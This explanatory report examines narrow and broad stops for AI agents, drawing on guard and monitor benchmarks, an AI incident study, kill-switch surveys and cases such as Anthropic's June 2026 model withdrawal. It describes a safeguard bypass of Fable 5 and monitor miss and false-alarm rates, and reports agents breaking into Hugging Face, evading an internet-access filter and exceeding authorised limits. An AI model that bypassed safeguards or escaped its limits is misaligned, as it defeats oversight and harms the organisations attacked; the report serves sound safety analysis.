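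How much useful work a block prevents depends on whether that work needs the blocked action. *LEANGUARD* (2026) shows this with a guard that checks tool calls against formal rules. In one set-up, the agents could read information but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks through the prompt fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecoms, where the harmless tasks rarely involved changing a record, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the success rate on harmless tasks stayed at about 75%.

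The same read-only rule would stop the retailer's refund agent from paying anyone but would barely affect the agent that answers questions. The rule also wouldn't control what either agent tells shoppers. In the customer-service and travel tests, attacks that did their harm through the reply itself still succeeded 30.2% of the time, compared with 41.0% without the guard.

False alarms are the other main source of lost work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tests guards for agents that plan physical actions. The guard that preserved the most useful work wrongly flagged 3.36% of safe tasks, and agents using it finished 63.76%, compared with 64.77% for agents without a guard. Guards with more false alarms generally had lower completion rates. Another guard, RoboGuard, failed to detect 82.05% of attacks, yet only 23.85% ended in a hazard, apparently because RoboGuard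 had the agent revise its plan, which seems to prevent some harm even when the guard doesn't detect the attack.

*StepGuard* attributes some false alarms to its guard putting too much weight on a sensitive tool or suspicious text, and too little on whether the user authorised the action and what the action does. A guard monitoring a refund agent would be especially prone to this, since paying money is both sensitive and the agent's job.

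A message in the middle of a task can be less destructive than those in KILLBENCH. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tests a short reminder given just before an agent acts. In 32 harmless cases, the agent always went on to make a tool call, and it called the correct function in 94% of them. This is encouraging, but with only 32 cases, the true rate of failing to make a call could still be as high as about 9%.

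Interruptions can also make an agent worse at ordinary work. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a second model watches an agent answer questions and intervenes when the agent seems to be going off track. The second model raised scores by 1.84 points without training and by 6.66 with it, even though it intervened less than once per task on average. On a harder task, the untrained version lowered scores. These results suggest that a company should test the supervising model as well as the agent, but they don't show whether interventions prevent damage, because the tasks were harmless.

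### Raising the alarm before the harm

Checking each action separately misses harm that builds up over several actions. An agent might read a confidential file, summarize it and email the summary to someone outside the company. Each step can look fine alone, but together they leak data. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor that tries to predict such violations.

The monitor tracks the most sensitive data an agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. It combines these into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 recorded runs to estimate how likely an agent is to move from any level to any other in one step. An agent that reaches the violated level stays there, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

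From these estimates, the monitor can work out the risk several steps ahead. An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation on the next step, a 74% chance of staying mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, where the chance of a violation is 7% per step. Its chance of a violation within two steps is therefore

0.13 + (0.74 × 0.13) + (0.13 × 0.07) ≈ 0.24

The chance of a violation within five steps is 46.3%. The monitor raises an alarm when this figure crosses a threshold. It uses separate estimates for each kind of task because the risks differ. An agent at the mild level had an 85% chance of a violation within five steps in research and communication tasks, while the chance stayed below 5% at every level in system administration and debugging.

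Dhodapkar and Pishori tested the monitor on 72 further runs, 38 with violations and 34 without. It caught 36 of the 38 (94.7%), on average 3.7 steps before the violation. It raised false alarms on four of the 34 safe runs (11.8%). An AI model that judged each step separately caught 52.6% and raised false alarms on 38.2%. When shown the last three actions, that model caught 57.9% but raised false alarms on 47.1%.

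The monitor's advantage may come largely from information about the kind of task. Across the study's 357 runs, violations occurred in all 100 research and communication runs, 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, and only six of the other 157. A rule that flagged every run in the first two groups before it began would have caught 96.8% of the violations and wrongly flagged 11.7% of the safe runs. The monitor performed almost exactly as well, even though the rule uses no information about what the agent is doing. The rule would also be useless for sparing good work, because it amounts to banning two kinds of task.

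Some of the labeled violations may have been harmless. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that their system could detect that an agent had sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent had removed the sensitive parts first. All the tasks were simulations, and nobody intervened when the alarm went off, so the results don't show how much harm an early stop would prevent.

The average run lasted 8.3 steps, so ending it at an early warning, 3.7 steps before a violation, could throw away much of the work. A company could instead hold only outgoing emails and let the agent finish its summary. Dhodapkar and Pishori similarly list blocking the action, warning the agent, asking a person and suggesting a safer alternative as possible responses.

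### When nearly every alarm is false

A monitor that performs well in a test can still be wrong nearly every time in use, because tests contain far more harmful cases than ordinary business does. More than half of the runs in the *SafetyDrift* test ended in a violation. Suppose instead that a large company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor detects 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it produces

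- 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 correct alarms
- 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

so about one stop in 106 is right. Better detection hardly helps. Even if the monitor caught all ten harmful actions, only one stop in 101 would be right. For half the stops to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 105,000.

If each alarm paused the whole fleet for five minutes, the agents would run for just under a minute and a half on average between pauses, since a paused fleet raises no alarms. They would complete about 22% of their work. At that error rate, only narrow automatic stops are usable.

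If the company has 1,000 agents and each alarm pauses only the agent that caused it, the company loses the same 84 hours out of 24,000 hours of agent time, or 0.35%. Holding only the flagged action loses even less agent time. But if a person spends two minutes reviewing each flagged action, the reviews take about 34 hours a day, which is more than four people's work.

A second automatic check could reduce this. Suppose a slower monitor examines only the flagged actions, confirms 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves between eight and nine correct alarms and ten false ones a day, few enough for a person to review them all. Pausing the whole fleet for five minutes for each alarm would still stop it for about an hour and a half a day. These figures assume that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic if both put too much weight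 on the same sensitive tools.

The retailer's refund agent handles 240 refunds a day and makes twelve tool calls for each, or 2,880 calls in total. The same monitor would raise about three false alarms a day, which staff could easily check. If all 20 agents were equally busy, it would raise about 58 a day, and pausing the whole fleet for each one would stop work for nearly five hours.

The assumed 0.1% is also much lower than the false-alarm rates in the experiments, although those count whole runs or tasks instead of single actions. If a million actions a day were divided into runs of 8.3 steps, nearly all of them safe, a rate of 11.8% per run would mean about 14,000 false alarms a day. A test with 34 safe runs is also too small to show that a monitor is good enough. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a company would need roughly 3,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

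With so many false stops, it also matters how easily someone can reverse one. JetStream says its single-agent stops are reversible, according to Help Net Security. Check Point warns that people will look for ways around security tools that interrupt work too readily.

During an attack, the same monitor's alarms are much more likely to be correct. If 10,000 of the million actions are harmful, it raises 9,500 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so about nine in ten are correct. A company could therefore hold single actions on an ordinary day, suspend an agent whose alarm rate rises well above its usual level, and consider a broader stop if alarm rates rise across many agents at once.

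## What incident records and surveys show

Experiments can measure how many planted attacks a monitor catches, but not how often people stop harmful AI systems in ordinary use. Perez looked for an answer in the AI Incident Database, the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Its entries include faked videos, crashes by self-driving cars and chatbots that gave bad medical advice.

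Perez used 80 of the 1,480 incidents in the May 2026 version to develop the method. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified the other 1,400, each reading the same summary and up to eight reports per incident. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

### Who stopped the system

In 972 of the 1,213 incidents (80%), nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. In one of them, in 2016, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, but Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already over. The 80% includes harms that ended before anyone could react, so it doesn't measure how often attempted stops failed.

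In the other 241 incidents, something did stop the system.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop inside the system | 32 | 13% |

The technical stop, the closest to what most people mean by a kill switch, is the rarest. But the categories describe who or what decided to stop the system more than how it was shut off. If the retailer's staff noticed the bad refunds and suspended the agent, that would probably count as a private decision, even if they used a kill switch. An hourly limit that halted the agent automatically would count as a technical stop.

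None of the codes Perez describes records how wide a stop was. Readers can't infer it from the categories either, since one court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro while another set aside a single debt raised by an automated Australian system. The study therefore can't settle whether narrow stops work. To find out, someone would have to review the 241 stops and record what each one halted, what kept running and whether the harm returned. Even then, the sample would probably lean towards broad stops, because withdrawing a whole service is more likely to make the news than suspending one refund agent.

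### What was missing when nobody stopped it

Perez also asked whether a stop would have been feasible, and found no incident in which it was impossible in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents in which nobody used a stop, someone had one available. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not in place. The technology was missing in 126 of these. In the remaining 506, the technical means existed, but nobody had the legal or institutional power to use them or to make someone else do so.

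Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts kept using it for years despite documented inaccuracy and racial skew. Switching it off would have been easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing and suspending it.

This kind of gap matters more to a regulator or to someone the agent has harmed than to a deployer, which doesn't need anyone's permission to switch off its own agent.

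The figures for autonomous systems are more useful to a deployer. Perez counts a system as autonomous if it pursues an objective over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision, so the group includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots as well as software agents. The table compares autonomous systems with systems that assist a human decision and with all other tools. The numbers of stopped incidents and unused stops are calculated from Perez's percentages and totals.

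| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Stop available but unused | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other tools | 883 | 155 | 190 | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 210 | 48 | 103 | 34 | 25 |
| Autonomous | 120 | 38 | 47 | 5 | 30 |

For autonomous systems, missing technology was the problem in 30 incidents and missing authority in 5, whereas missing authority was more common overall. More often still, in 47 incidents, someone had a stop and didn't use it. This may be the most useful number in the study for a deployer, because it suggests that besides having a stop, someone has to notice the harm and decide to act.

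Few of these incidents resemble the retailer's. Of the 30 that lacked the technology, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots and six involved software agents. Excluding physical harm, an autonomous system had no stop in only 11 incidents, eight for lack of technology and three for lack of authority. That is too few to support a conclusion about agents that handle money or records.

The table also shows that stops become more common as systems become more autonomous, from 18% of incidents to 23% and then 32%. The pattern held when Perez controlled for the type of harm. This may be because people are warier of autonomous machines or because the machines are more dangerous, and Perez says the evidence can't separate these explanations.

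Perez found only two cases of a system resisting a stop. In 2022, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025, the chatbot Grok kept inserting political claims into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it. The low count isn't very reassuring, because the data end in May 2026, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

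### How far to trust the coding

The two models agreed on whether an incident belonged in the study 91% of the time, on what stopped the system 80% of the time, and on whether a stop was feasible 60% of the time. Chance agreement is high when most incidents fall into one category, so Perez also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for feasibility. Perez notes that kappa can understate agreement when one category dominates. Still, the models had reached 0.77 on what stopped the system in the last pilot, so the method worked less well on the full set.

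Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 incidents the models had agreed on and changed the coding of five. Perez chose mostly hard cases, so the error rate across the whole study is probably lower, but nobody knows by how much.

The finding that most incidents involved no stop holds up fairly well. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically and that needed no correction, 82.6% had no stop. Perez generally counted close calls as stops, and counting them as non-stops would raise the overall share of incidents without a stop from 80% to about 86%.

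The finding about missing authority is much more fragile. Perez instructed the models to code harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a lack of authority, reasoning that the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove the content. But Perez also accepts that reliably screening out such content isn't technically feasible. A keyword search found this rule in both models' explanations for 249 of the 506 cases. If those 249 were coded as lacking technology instead, missing authority would account for 41% of the absent stops, not 80%.

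It is also hard to distinguish an unused stop from an absent one. If a company could switch off its own system but no law required it to, one coder might count the stop as available, and another might count it as absent because nobody could compel the company to use it. The models' labels differed on this point in 273 of the 972 incidents without a stop. Where no other rule applied, Perez counted the stop as available, so the total of 340 unused stops may be too high. The count of 47 unused stops for autonomous systems depends less on this convention, because Perez personally settled the disagreements about those systems.

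The database contains only incidents that somebody reported. If the retailer had caught its refund agent after two bad payments, the incident would probably not have been recorded. The study therefore probably understates how often people stop AI systems successfully. Nobody knows what share of all incidents the database captures.

### What developers publish about their agents

A deployer choosing an agent can at least check whether it comes with a stop. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what developers had published about 30 prominent agents by 31 December 2025. It covers 12 chat applications, five agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents. It includes only publicly available agents capable of general-purpose work, so it leaves out specialised products and companies' internal agents.

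Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 AI agents they examined. Another four had no documented stop even though they can run without supervision: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n. An agent may have a stop that its documentation doesn't mention. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct a draft, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They didn't test any of the stops, so the count of 20 relies on developers' claims.

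Their most important finding for narrow stops is that some business platforms only let a customer stop all its agents or withdraw the deployment. They don't say how many. If the retailer ran its 20 agents on such a platform, it couldn't use the platform's controls to suspend only the refund agent. It would have to revoke that agent's credential at the payment service instead.

Users also can't easily interrupt five of the 30 agents, including Perplexity's Comet browser, partway through a task. A stop that works only between tasks would be acceptable when the task is a single refund, but not when it is a batch of several hundred.

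Twelve of the 30 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit, which makes it harder to tell which agent to stop. Ten provide a detailed record of the agent's actions.

Almost all the agents run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. If one of these families' developers withdrew a model, agents from many companies could stop at once. Nine agents explicitly let customers choose models from different providers, so those customers may have a fallback.

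### What companies report about their own readiness

ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, asked people in those and related jobs how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident. More than 3,400 people worldwide responded to the poll. On this question, 56% didn't know, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% thought it would take longer. Even a halt within an hour could allow serious losses, since a full hour of the retailer's bad refunds would cost £3,600.

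The answers in Europe were similar. SecurityBrief UK's *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (2026) reports that 59% of 681 respondents didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt a system, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour.

A survey respondent who doesn't know how quickly their company could stop its AI may work for one that could do it in minutes. A privacy officer, for example, might never have asked the engineers. But an organisation can lose a lot of time if the person who spots the harm doesn't know whom to call.

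ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that only 12% of poll respondents say their organisation has a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tests it regularly. IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* reports that 39% of respondents to the poll didn't know whether their organisation had such a process.

ISACA is a more independent source than a company that sells security software, but it still has some commercial interest. It sells training and credentials in AI security, and it promoted three new credentials in the same announcement as the results.

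In a survey by Kiteworks, a software vendor, 79% of professionals had no tested way to shut down a running agent. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026) also gives a lower figure, 70%, for those who hadn't deployed a kill switch. The figures can both be true if about 9% had a kill switch they hadn't tested.

Kiteworks ran the survey in the second quarter of 2026, and nearly all respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Half were in the EU or the UK, and 36% worked in technology. Kiteworks generally calculates its percentages from all 459 respondents, but only 64% had AI in production, and the others may have had nothing to stop. If every kill switch belonged to an organisation with AI in production, 47% of those organisations had one and 33% had tested it. These are upper limits, but they measure readiness more fairly than the headline figures.

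Kiteworks claims that the gap has widened, because it had forecast that 60% would lack a kill switch. But its earlier report, *Data Security and Compliance Risk*, found that 40% already had one, so the 60% looks more like a survey result than a prediction. That survey covered 225 people, and the fall from 40% to 30% in the share with a kill switch may only reflect who answered each time. The 2026 report also gives two conflicting figures, 73% and 50%, for the share of organisations that can't produce a complete record of their AI's data access within one business day.

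The earlier Kiteworks survey is more useful for comparing controls, because the same people answered about all of them. Of those surveyed, 58% reported having monitoring, 59% human review, and 40% a kill switch. If those answers are accurate, many companies could watch an agent do damage without a ready way to stop it.

Neither Kiteworks nor ISACA separates narrow stops from broad ones in these figures. Kiteworks scores a kill switch or the ability to terminate an agent as a single item, and ISACA asks about halting "an AI system". A retailer whose 20 agents share one key could truthfully report that it has a kill switch and can use it within minutes, even though it can only stop all 20 at once. Surveys would be more informative if they asked companies how long it took, in their last drill, to stop one agent and to stop all of them.

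## Cases in which an AI service was stopped

Surveys rarely measure how broad a company's stops are, but outsiders can see from a well-documented case what was shut off, what kept running and who bore the consequences. The best-documented case so far is Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026.

### A ban on foreigners that cut off everyone

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers that block many cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

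At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time that Friday, Anthropic received an order from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to a customer's lawsuit reported in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*.

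Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the country. So Anthropic switched off both models for all customers but kept its other models running. GitHub (2026), for example, suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant, Copilot, but continued to offer Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5.

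The retailer would be in the same position if its four payment agents shared a login. Forrester's *Total Recall* argues that nationality checks would have spared Anthropic from suspending everyone's access, but adds that companies hosting or reselling the models, and their customers, would also have had to enforce the restriction. That would be hard because, as the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out, many requests reach a model through internal tools and autonomous agents. An agent has no nationality, so someone would have to establish which people could use each one.

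### Whether the models had to go off at all

The dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Forrester, which cites the security specialist Katie Moussouris, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security issues but complied when asked to fix it. It identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

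US officials gave more than one reason for acting. One official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the bypass had alarmed the administration, which first asked Anthropic, unsuccessfully, to pause the release. The official wanted the models locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. The order emphasised a different danger. Freifeld and Shepardson report in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models.

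David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the case most strongly. By his account, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises, the bypass made a cyber weapon workable, and Anthropic refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It also argued that recalling every model with a narrow bypass would halt nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet prevent all bypasses. Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

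The comparison with other models is probably the most important part of this argument. Anthropic later tested eight of them, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reports that all eight could produce the exploit demonstration. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 did very little to hinder an attacker. However, Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they cover only what was in the Amazon report. An official could reasonably have worried about what else the same technique would make a much stronger model produce.

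The government has published less. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing in July that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says researchers at that centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding is hard to reconcile with an emergency, though the researchers may have reached it only after the order.

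Both sides eventually settled on a fix, so their disagreement was over whether Fable 5 should keep running while Anthropic built it. The answer depends on how much harm the bypass could have done in those weeks, and nobody has published an estimate. Anthropic says it knows of no bypass that led to a harmful result.

Even if some stop was justified, this one had a poor target. The Amazon report demonstrated a problem with one kind of request, but the order restricted people by nationality. Under the order as written, a foreign agency with an American accomplice could still have used the models, while a Canadian who wanted help with a spreadsheet could not. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order's legal basis novel and uncertain, and says the rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries. The scope widened from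 one kind of request to all requests from foreigners, and then to all requests from anyone.

### What the withdrawal cost

The order hindered people who were trying to make the models safer. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while it was evaluating them. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Rozenshtein warns that even a control limited to the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

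The Next Web's report focuses on Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada. Legion sued the government on 23 June, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". There are reasons to discount this claim. It was made in a lawsuit, Legion could still use Anthropic's other models, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, which left very little time to become dependent on it. Legion argues that competitors move so fast that a company that falls behind cannot catch up.

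Forrester thought the withdrawal of Fable 5 was unlikely to affect businesses substantially, because few had built the model into their products. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* also describes the immediate effect as limited. These are informed judgements made within days of the withdrawal, not measurements.

The blog post *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) offers measurements based on data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many developers and counts the tokens, or small pieces of text, that they send. The table shows the weekly token total and three developers' shares of it. MiniMax and GLM are Chinese model families.

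| Week in June 2026 | Total tokens | Anthropic | MiniMax | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before the release) | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 12.0% | 0% |
| 9–15 (release and withdrawal) | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 15.6% | 0% |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 11.6% | 4.7% |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 11.3% | 6.7% |

The data in *Quantitative Analysis* don't fully support its conclusion that Anthropic lost 3.1 percentage points because of the withdrawal and that GLM gained most of them. MiniMax lost 4.3 points in the same two weeks, although no government had withdrawn its models. A new GLM model, at a tenth of Fable 5's price, came out on 16 June and would presumably have won customers without the withdrawal. The zeros for GLM are also wrong, since the post's daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, or nearly 2% of the total.

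Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of Fable 5's release to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, which was still about a trillion more than in the week before the release. The withdrawal did not cause a collapse in traffic on this one service, and customers may have gone back to Anthropic's older models. The data don't include companies that buy directly from Anthropic or through a large cloud provider.

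None of these figures includes the work of switching. The National Law Review advised companies to look for every system that called either model, including test systems and software that automatically picks up the newest version. Gartner advised them not to accept Anthropic's default substitute for everything. Some work could move to another model, but work that couldn't tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour should pause. Work that relied specifically on the missing model's ability might have to go back to people.

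If the retailer had run its 20 agents on Fable 5, it could have moved its product-description agent to an older model the same evening. It would have been wise to keep the refund agent off until someone had tested the substitute on a few hundred old cases. The retailer would still have had two or three difficult days, even though the older models stayed available.

### How access came back

Access returned in stages.

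| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Customers worldwide | A small group of trusted partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | The government approves access for selected US organisations |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | Selected US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

The first stage covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes a letter in which Lutnick found that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners. Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5 even though it has fewer safeguards. Its users were few and known, so the government could approve them by name. Fable 5 had too many users for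 that, and its return depended on controlling what they could ask.

Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in the Amazon report. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When a request is blocked, the service notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, an older model. This is a stop by kind of use, the narrowest that fits the harm in the report. Anthropic restored the service about two and a half weeks after the order.

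The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles others. Opus 4.8 is one of the eight models that Anthropic found could produce the same exploit demonstration, so a user who triggers the new classifier may get the same answer from the older model unless it refuses. This arrangement makes sense if the aim is to keep people from using Fable 5's greater abilities, but it does little to prevent the behaviour that led to the order.

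Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier wrongly flags more requests in routine coding and debugging, but doesn't publish how many. A programmer whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so each false stop does much less harm than a refusal would. A developer can therefore tolerate many more mistakes from a filter that downgrades the service than from one that cuts it off.

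According to the German broadcaster DW, Anthropic has to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government and cooperate on rules for future models. Lutnick kept the option for his department to reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic fails to do so or if circumstances change.

### Grok: one harm, two widths

A few months earlier, governments and a developer had responded to the same harm with stops, some broader than others. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its built-in chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real people to undress them or put them in sexual poses. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. In this case, the harm had already happened and was growing by the hour.

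Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely in January, and the Philippines soon followed. People there lost the chatbot's harmless functions along with the image editing. The company left the chatbot running and restricted its image functions. It first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then do harm, but subscribers still could, and the same function remained free in Grok's separate app. Several days later, the company announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes, including for subscribers.

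The first restriction made a similar mistake to the order against Anthropic, because it distinguished between users when the problem was what they asked for. The second addressed the harm itself, but it worked only when a filter recognised both a real person and a revealing outfit.

A national block doesn't depend on a filter, but it only restricts users inside the country. Malaysia's block stopped people there from using Grok, but someone in another country could still make a picture of a Malaysian woman and post it. In that respect, the broader stop was less complete than the narrower one, which applied wherever the user was. The blocks probably mattered more as pressure on the company. All three countries restored access by early February, after the company had given assurances about its safeguards. But regulators elsewhere were pressing the company at the same time, so it is unclear how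 much of the change was due to the blocks.

### Developers that stopped their own work

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody stopped them in time. By OpenAI's account, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible, or move to contain them, until 20 July. The office of US Rep. Lieu says in *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) that the agents went unchecked for four days. Lieu is arguing for a new law, but OpenAI's own dates do not show a faster response.

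In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In this form of training, a model attempts tasks repeatedly and learns from the scores. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. After discovering that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments.

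Customers could keep using the models that both companies had already released, because training and testing run separately from the service that customers use. Most of the disruption fell on the developers, whose work was delayed. The stops were broad within the laboratory but almost invisible outside it, so they are weak evidence about whether either company could stop one customer's agent without disturbing the others.

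OpenAI's next stop began narrowly and then widened. On 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. The Associated Press links the wider pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. On either account, widening the stop was sensible if OpenAI suspected that its other runs had the same weakness.

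OpenAI said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It does not appear to have announced an end to the pause by 7 October. ChatGPT has kept running, but customers may now feel some of the effects, because OpenAI has reportedly shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

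### Cars that stopped in the wrong place

A driverless car can cause harm by stopping. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes sent a request to Waymo's remote staff first to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and cars waiting at junctions blocked the traffic behind them.

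Waymo suspended its service in the city that evening and resumed it the next day. Passengers lost their rides, and the disruption also affected other road users, who had never agreed to it. Waymo later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most of the individual decisions went well. The fallback failed because it could handle occasional requests from cars but not requests from the whole fleet at once.

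If ten people could each answer one request a minute and 200 cars sent requests at once, the last car in the queue would wait 20 minutes, even if no car sent a second request. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they would need to send fewer requests.

A Cruise taxi caused a much worse accident in the same city on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of the driverless car, which braked but struck her and came to a halt. The car then tried to pull over, which is normally safer than waiting in a lane. It had not detected that she was underneath, and it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Staying where it was would have done less harm, but that was the wrong behaviour for Waymo's cars two years later. A car therefore can't have one fixed safe state. It needs enough information about its surroundings to choose between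 several, and it may not have that information when it has to stop.

The stop that followed grew wider, as Anthropic's did, but this time the company chose to widen it. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver and accused the company of misrepresenting how safe they were. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver behind the wheel. Two days later, it halted its driverless trips in every other American city. That was probably reasonable, since all the cars used the same software and a pedestrian in Texas could just as easily have ended up under one.

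In 2024, Cruise put some cars back on the road with human drivers, but it never restored its driverless taxi service. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The suspension wasn't the only cause, but more than a year without driverless passengers probably contributed. Anthropic, by contrast, had other models to sell while two of them were off. A company with a single product has much more to lose from a broad stop, and more reason to delay one.

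### The stops that nobody reports

These cases, like those in the AI Incident Database, probably over-represent broad stops and obvious failures. Anthropic's classifiers were diverting individual requests before the June order and still do, but no newspaper would report one of those diversions. Published cases are therefore poor evidence that most stops are broad or that narrow ones usually fail.

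A single case can show that an order against some users can cut off all of them, but not how often that happens or what a different stop would have achieved. For example, the June 2026 case can't show whether anyone would have used the bypass to do damage if Fable 5 had been left on.

Developers could fill part of this gap with fairly little effort by publishing, for each narrow stop, how many requests it halted, how many of those were harmless, and how long it took to restore the service to people stopped by mistake. Anthropic has released one number for its new classifier, the 99%, which measures only how well the classifier blocks the known technique.

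## Repairing what an agent has already done

Suspending an agent doesn't cancel the payments it has already requested or correct the records it has altered. Remediation, the work of finding and repairing such effects, can be narrow or broad, much like a stop. A company can correct one wrong entry in a database, or it can restore the whole database to last night's version and lose today's good entries along with the bad ones.

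### Four kinds of effect

The right repair depends on how far an effect has got and whether anyone can take it back.

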